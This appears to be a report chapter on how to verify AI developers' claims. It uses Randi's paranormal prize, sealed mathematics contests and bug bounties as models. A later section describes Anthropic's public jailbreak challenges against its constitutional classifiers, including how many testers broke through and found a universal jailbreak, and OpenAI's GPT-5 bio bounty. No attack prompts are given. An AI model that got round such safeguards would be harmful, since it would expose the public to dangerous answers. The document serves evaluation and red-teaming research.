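All these methods prove that somebody had a document or performed a calculation. South and colleagues write that a proof about an evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and none of these methods proves that the test was good or that the developer reported all its results.

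In the earlier example of good and bad systems, an honestly reported pass had a likelihood ratio of 4. If developers whose systems failed would fake a pass 5% of the time, the ratio falls to about 3.4, and a proof of the score restores it to 4. If a developer instead reports only the best of ten results, the ratio is about 1.12, and a proof cannot raise it because the reported pass was genuine.

For leading AI developers, selective reporting is probably a bigger problem than invented scores. Even if OpenAI had attached a flawless proof to the 99% on Astra's launch page, readers would not have learned about the 62.7% in the Standard harness. Proofs are more useful when fraud is a serious possibility, such as when an unfamiliar company resells access to a model or rival governments want to check each other's claims.

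Secure hardware helps least with claims that a model lacks a skill. A chip can certify that the model failed every task, but not that the testers used good prompts or that the model performed as well as it could. Evaluators need transcripts to investigate these questions, and an enclave that releases only a total score hides them. The developer and the evaluator could agree to release a random sample of transcripts, though this would reveal some of the test questions.

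A public log can reduce selective reporting if the enclave automatically records every run, including those that crash. But the developer can still practise on its own machines with similar questions and start the official run only when it expects to pass. An evaluator can make this harder by writing new questions, keeping them secret until the developer has committed to the weights, and allowing only one run.

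## Prizes, sealed challenges and bounties

An evaluator who writes fresh questions, keeps them secret and allows a single run is holding a small contest. Public contests extend this approach. In a capability challenge, an organiser sets a task and invites claimants to show they can do it. In a bounty, a developer claims that something is safe and pays anyone who proves otherwise. Outsiders can take part without inside access, but how much they learn depends heavily on the rules.

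### Randi's million dollars

Some of the most carefully worded rules come from tests of psychics. In 1964 the magician James Randi offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal ability under controlled conditions. The prize reached $1 million in 1996. About a thousand people had applied by the time his foundation, JREF, ended the challenge in 2015, and nobody had won.

The first rule in JREF's *Application for Status of Claimant* (2011) required applicants to state in advance exactly what they would do. Both sides then had to agree on the limits of the test and on what would count as success and failure. Randi had told earlier applicants in *The Psychic Challenge*, "We do not act as judges," which he could say because a good protocol leaves nothing about the result to judge.

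In 2014, for example, a salesman named Fei Wang claimed that his hand gave off a force people could feel. He and a stand-in took turns behind a curtain, in an order set by drawing a coloured ball. Volunteers who could not see or hear them then said which turn had produced the force. Wang needed eight correct answers out of nine, so the test ended when the first two volunteers were wrong.

The claimant also needs protection from a bad test. When Randi tested four Italian dowsers in 1979, each first had to show that his method worked on an exposed pipe with water running through it. All four accepted the conditions and said they were at least 99% sure of success, but they all failed. One, whose nearest marker was 2.4 metres from the pipe, blamed his failure on sunspots. An AI developer could likewise run its model on practice tasks in the organiser's harness and confirm in writing that the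 set-up works, so that it raises any complaint about the settings before it sees the score.

Applicants had to pass a preliminary test before the formal one. JREF's associates usually conducted the preliminary test where the applicant lived, and nobody ever passed it. Anyone who failed had to wait 12 months before reapplying and could apply only twice. The Center for Inquiry Investigations Group, which offers $500,000 for a similar demonstration, has a comparable waiting period. Its terms also require a stricter final test and advise applicants to test themselves privately first (CFIIG, 2023).

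Randi's rules had two weaknesses that an AI challenge should avoid. The sponsor ran the formal test, and it could use the records freely but had no duty to publish them. With those repaired, a fair challenge has:

- an exact claim, including the conditions under which it holds;
- a pass mark and a method of analysis that both sides accept beforehand;
- a judge with no stake in the result, or a result that needs no judge;
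- blinding, so that nobody who could influence the result knows which answer would help whom;
- a limit on retries;
- a duty to publish every result, including failures and broken runs.

### Keeping bluffers out

A claimant without the ability passes with the false-pass probability, *a*. If the prize is *V* and entering costs *c*, entering earns such a claimant *aV* − *c* on average. A bluffer who cares only about money stays out if *aV* is less than *c*. With a prize of $1 million and an entry cost of $1,000, *a* has to be below 0.001 to keep the bluffer out. A genuine claimant who passes with probability *b* enters if *bV* is more than *c*, so in a good test *c*/*V* lies between *a* and *b*.

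Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least eight out of nine right. If this were the only test, each attempt would be worth about $19,500 to them. Requiring a second test of the same kind lowers that value to about $380, while a claimant who is right 95% of the time still has an 86% chance of passing both.

The New England Skeptical Society worked with a man who believed he could influence coin tosses and had been choosing a subset of his data after the fact. He was disappointed to learn that Randi would not pay for a result at the 5% significance level, the usual standard in many sciences. At that level, someone purely guessing would have had a 5% chance of winning the $1 million prize, making each attempt worth $50,000 on average.

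*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same condition to drug approval. In its example, a company that knows its drug is useless can pay $10 million for a trial that useless drugs pass 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, the company would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average, so it does. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. Lowering the pass rate for useless drugs to 0.5% would make testing them unprofitable again.

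The same statistical test can therefore be strict enough for one claimant and too lax for another. For an AI developer, *V* includes the sales and investment that passing would bring, which could be worth far more than any prize. If a developer expects $100 million in extra business and spends $100,000 on entering, the limit is the same 0.001, even if the organiser offers only a certificate.

A prize can grow with the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues prove that a useless product is never profitable if its average payout is no more than the cost of entry, and they show how to build such payouts from the evidence. For example, a claimant who says he can call 90% of coin tosses might stake $1,000. Each correct call multiplies the stake by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each wrong one by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. These multipliers are likelihood ratios, so the payout is proportional to the evidence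 he produces. Someone who guesses would get back $1,000 on average, while ten correct calls in a row would pay about $357,000. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) lists later extensions, including some with several claimants of differing quality.

This condition deters only people who know they are bluffing. The dowsers expected to win, and sincere believers will enter whatever their true odds. If a thousand of them each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A sponsor with many applicants therefore needs a much lower false-pass probability than the bluffing condition requires. If each applicant's chance is one in a million, the chance of a lucky winner falls to 0.1%. AI companies can also be sincerely wrong, and entrants who want publicity may not mind losing.

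### What a strict test misses

Strict tests make small effects hard to prove. The ganzfeld experiment, for example, looks for telepathy between people in separate rooms. The Daily Grail, a website that covers the paranormal, estimated that proving an effect of the claimed size would take 989 sessions and more than four years, and the result would still have a 1 in 200 chance of being luck. The writer expected Randi to demand odds of a million to one, and meeting them would cost well over the prize money.

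NESS (2013) replied that this was true but irrelevant, because the challenge was for people who publicly claimed dramatic powers. Arithmetic supports both sides. Someone who can call 95% of coin tosses has a 92% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right, while a guesser has a 1 in 5,000 chance. Someone who can call only 55% needs about 1,900 tosses for a 90% chance of passing a test that a guesser passes once in 1,000 attempts. The challenge was a fair test of dramatic powers, but someone with a faint one had almost no hope of passing it. The unclaimed million is therefore evidence against dramatic powers but very weak evidence against faint ones.

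The critics also have a point that four years of work to enter would put off bluffers even if the pass mark were quite lenient. The sponsor would want a pass mark that is extremely unlikely to be reached by chance mainly to avoid paying sincere entrants who got lucky.

A short contest can test some claims about AI, such as whether a model can prove new theorems, but not others, such as whether the model is two percentage points better than a rival.

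### Sealed problems

Mathematicians adopted several of these rules in 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had solved all ten but had never posted the answers online or presented them in talks. They put the answers on a website in encrypted form, then released the readable versions on 13 February. Encryption hid the answers from the contestants, and posting them beforehand committed the mathematicians to them, much as publishing a hash does.

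Sealing did not control what contestants did. They ran their own models, and nobody graded the proofs formally. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimated that at least five of an internal model's ten attempts were probably correct. The company had first thought a sixth was correct too, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. OpenAI disclosed all this and conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". The results therefore show what the model could do with human help, but not what it could do alone.

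For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every test themselves. Contestants handed over software that called publicly available models. The organisers started it on their own rented servers, gave it ten problems and 24 hours, and allowed no further contact. Editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three expert referees reviewed each solution. Contestants had to let the organisers publish everything, so nobody could withdraw after a bad result. According to *Nature*, this was the first test to combine research-level problems, answers missing from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

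| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the models | Contestants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Blind referees | Blind referees, with negative scores |
| OpenAI's model | At least 5 of 10, by its own estimate | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
| Best system | No official result | 7 of 10, for about $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |

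The figures for the last two rounds come from First Proof (2026). The best system in both was ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that calls OpenAI's models many times, along with some from other companies. A gain of two problems between rounds is only about one standard error, since each round had ten new problems. The large cost difference between ProofCouncil and a single query is more informative, because both were tested on the same problems under the same conditions.

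Experts grading blind still have to decide what counts as a pass. The referees in June passed a proof if it needed only minor revisions. When unsure, they asked whether a specialist's correction would need checking again. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, put the best result at "six or seven" out of ten.

Before the June round, the organisers also tried candidate problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten problems that made the final list, so the test was harder than a random sample of short research problems. Even when an answer is secret, a system may be able to derive it from published work. Three systems solved the second problem, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar question.

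In October, systems lost points for wrong answers but not for blanks. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. This is the same as the bluffing condition, with the lost point in place of the entry fee. Anthropic's entry left some problems unanswered. The one system built on a freely downloadable model made major errors in every answer it gave.

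AI companies help to pay for these tests. First Proof took no money for its first round but has since accepted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it says fund only scientific and outreach work. Its editors get none of the companies' money, and in June the problem authors promised not to work for AI companies while contributing to First Proof. Publishing the logs and referee reports is probably a better safeguard than these restrictions, because a critic can look for favouritism in them without asking permission.

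### Problems that nobody has solved

An organiser doesn't have to hide the answer if nobody knows it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures from problems that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so software checks the proofs. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) presented the benchmark as a more rigorous version of the informal practice of using Erdős problems to track AI progress.

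Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model has no internet connection, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts that month. The other solutions came from different models, larger budgets or people, so the gap between two and 17 does not show that Epoch had underestimated Astra. Epoch lists its own more generous attempts separately and does not count them towards any score. The fixed budget makes the comparison between models fair, but a failure shows only that the model could not solve the problem for $300. The solved problems can also enter the training data of later models. Epoch deals with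 this by dropping them and comparing the models on the rest, which will leave fewer and probably harder problems each time.

ARC Prize also limits computing power in its public contests. In 2025 it offered a $700,000 grand prize for scoring 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the games that Astra later played. Entries ran offline under a tight computing limit, and winners had to publish their code. The best entry scored about 24%, so no one won the grand prize. Companies could not enter models that run only on their own servers, so the results showed what open software could do with limited computing power, but not much about the leading commercial systems.

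First Proof excludes some important models too, because it accepts only those that the public can use. That keeps the results relevant to ordinary mathematicians but leaves out the unreleased models behind the boldest claims. OpenAI says that a single agent given a single prompt produced nearly every paper in its October release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. A sealed challenge could test the claim sooner. OpenAI would give the organisers temporary access to the model, and they would submit ten unpublished problems once each and publish all ten answers.

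### What an unclaimed bounty shows

A developer that offers a bounty for flaws hopes nobody will claim it. How much an unclaimed bounty should reassure readers depends on how likely testers were to find a flaw if there was one. If each of *N* testers would find an existing flaw with probability *q*, independently of the others, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. If there is no flaw, the bounty is certain to go unclaimed. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no flaw" is therefore 1/(1 − *q*)ᴺ.

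| Chance that each tester finds the flaw | 10 testers | 50 testers | 100 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 13 | 169 |

Suppose each skilled tester has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in a safeguard if it exists. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the safeguard has no such flaw would become 88% confident if 100 testers tried and reported nothing, but only 55% confident if ten did. A company that announces "nobody claimed the reward" without saying how many people tried has therefore told readers almost nothing. Reporting how many people signed up is not much better, since many may never have started.

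The table is also too optimistic, because testers tend to think alike. There might be a 50% chance that today's methods can find the flaw, in which case each tester has a 4% chance of finding it, and a 50% chance that the flaw is of a kind nobody would think of. The average is still 2%, but the ratio for 100 testers who report nothing drops from 7.5 to about 2. Recruiting a few people with different skills might help, while another hundred with the same background would hardly make a difference.

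Some testers may also find a flaw and not report it. If half of those who find one report it, the ratio for 100 testers falls to 2.7.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested its "constitutional classifiers" this way in 2024 and again in 2025. These are filters that check what a user asks a model and what the model answers. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who got answers to all ten of its forbidden questions with one approach, but nobody succeeded.

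However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic built a version that refused fewer and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels to pass. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in more than 300,000 conversations. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The unclaimed reward was evidence about a stricter filter that customers never used, and anyone who had taken it as evidence about the second system would have been wrong. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both outcomes with the numbers readers need to interpret them.

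In January 2026 the company reported on a cheaper new version. Testers had made 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The new version may well be stronger than the one in the public test, but 1,700 hours was too short a search to show this from the lack of universal jailbreaks alone. If testers found them at the old rate, one per 3,700 hours, they would still have a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The likelihood ratio in favour of an unbreakable system over one as weak as the old one is therefore only about 1.6. This comparison is crude, because the old rate rests on a single success and the testers may have differed in skill.

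### What the reward buys

The payouts in the public test came to about $15 per hour of testing. If one universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find, a professional who charges $100 an hour would need a reward of about $370,000 to work for the money alone. Many people take part for fun or reputation, and skilled testers will need fewer hours than average. But a criminal group or a government might value a working attack at far more than the bounty. An unclaimed $15,000 reward is decent evidence that the flaw is not cheap to find, but we can't conclude anything from it about an attacker with a million dollars to spend.

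Developers could learn more by raising the reward until someone claims it. The final reward is a rough price for breaking the safeguard, which readers could compare across models.

The developer usually writes the rules as well, and can make a bounty hard to win without saying so. It can count only universal jailbreaks, although a person planning an attack may need just one answer. It can ban accounts during the test, limit the number of attempts, or decide for itself whether an answer was harmful enough. Some of these limits are realistic, since real attackers also lose their accounts. An outside judge should decide disputed claims, because the developer saves money and embarrassment by rejecting them.

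Secrecy terms can limit what the public learns from a bounty. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI selected the testers and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Keeping attack methods secret is sensible, but under a blanket agreement outsiders can't tell whether anyone won. Testers should at least be free to say that they took part, how long they tried, and whether the developer accepted their claim, since none of this would help an attacker.

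### Testers without an invitation

A bounty protects the people who follow its rules. Someone who finds a flaw outside those rules may have broken the product's terms of use, and could lose an account or face a lawsuit. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing. It was also written with conventional security flaws in mind, so it is less clear how it applies to someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

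*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. A developer could reasonably attach conditions, such as requiring researchers to report serious flaws privately first and leave other people's data alone. In a bounty, this promise from the sponsor to the tester is more useful than the one Randi required of his applicants, who had to waive their right to sue the sponsor.

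Legal protection for researchers also makes an absence of public complaints about a safeguard stronger evidence that it works. If researchers fear that the developer will ban or threaten them, fewer will look for flaws and fewer will report what they find.

### When a claimant declines

The psychic Sylvia Browne accepted Randi's challenge on television in 2001. The Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge* records that JREF kept a clock on its website to count the time since she had agreed. She died in 2013 without taking the test. Another psychic accepted in 2011, then backed out and called the challenge "set up to make it impossible to pass".

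Refusals like these can be evidence against a claim, but the evidence is weaker if claimants with true claims would often refuse too. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and the terms are so reasonable that only 20% of claimants with true claims would refuse them, compared with 90% of those with false claims. A refusal then lowers the reader's belief to 18%. If the terms are so bad that 85% of claimants with true claims would also refuse, belief falls only to 49%.

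A refusal has to be interpreted in light of the challenge's terms. A developer has good reason to decline if the organiser wants a copy of the model's weights, insists on a harness in which the model cannot work properly, sets a pass mark far beyond the claim, or would publish dangerous details. It also has good reason to decline a challenge from a stranger on social media who offers no money, protocol or judge. A busy company will ignore hundreds of such challenges, whether or not its claims are true.

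A developer's refusal to be tested counts heavily against its claim when the test is cheap, the organiser is competent and would keep secrets, and the pass mark is no higher than the performance the developer has already advertised. It counts even more when the developer agreed to the terms and then withdrew, as Browne did, because the developer can no longer say that it was never properly asked.

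When a developer refuses a challenge, its counter-offer is often more revealing than the refusal. A developer that rejects one protocol but proposes another that a false claim would be just as unlikely to pass is behaving as a developer with a true claim would. If it rejects every version and changes its objection each time, readers can reasonably conclude that it expects to fail. An organiser that turns down a fair counter-offer can no longer fairly cite the developer's refusal as evidence against the claim.

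Under CFIIG's rules, if the two sides cannot agree on a protocol, the ability counts as "unproven". This is also the right default for AI claims, because it leaves the burden of persuasion on the claimant without calling the claim false. It fits OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the million-dollar prize problems in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Some caution is understandable, since a Cambridge team had found that the computer-checked version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper. A few months' delay for checking is weak evidence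 against the result. But a mathematical proof endangers nobody, and OpenAI chose to announce it before anyone outside could read it. The longer it stays unpublished without a stated release date, the more the delay should count against the claim.
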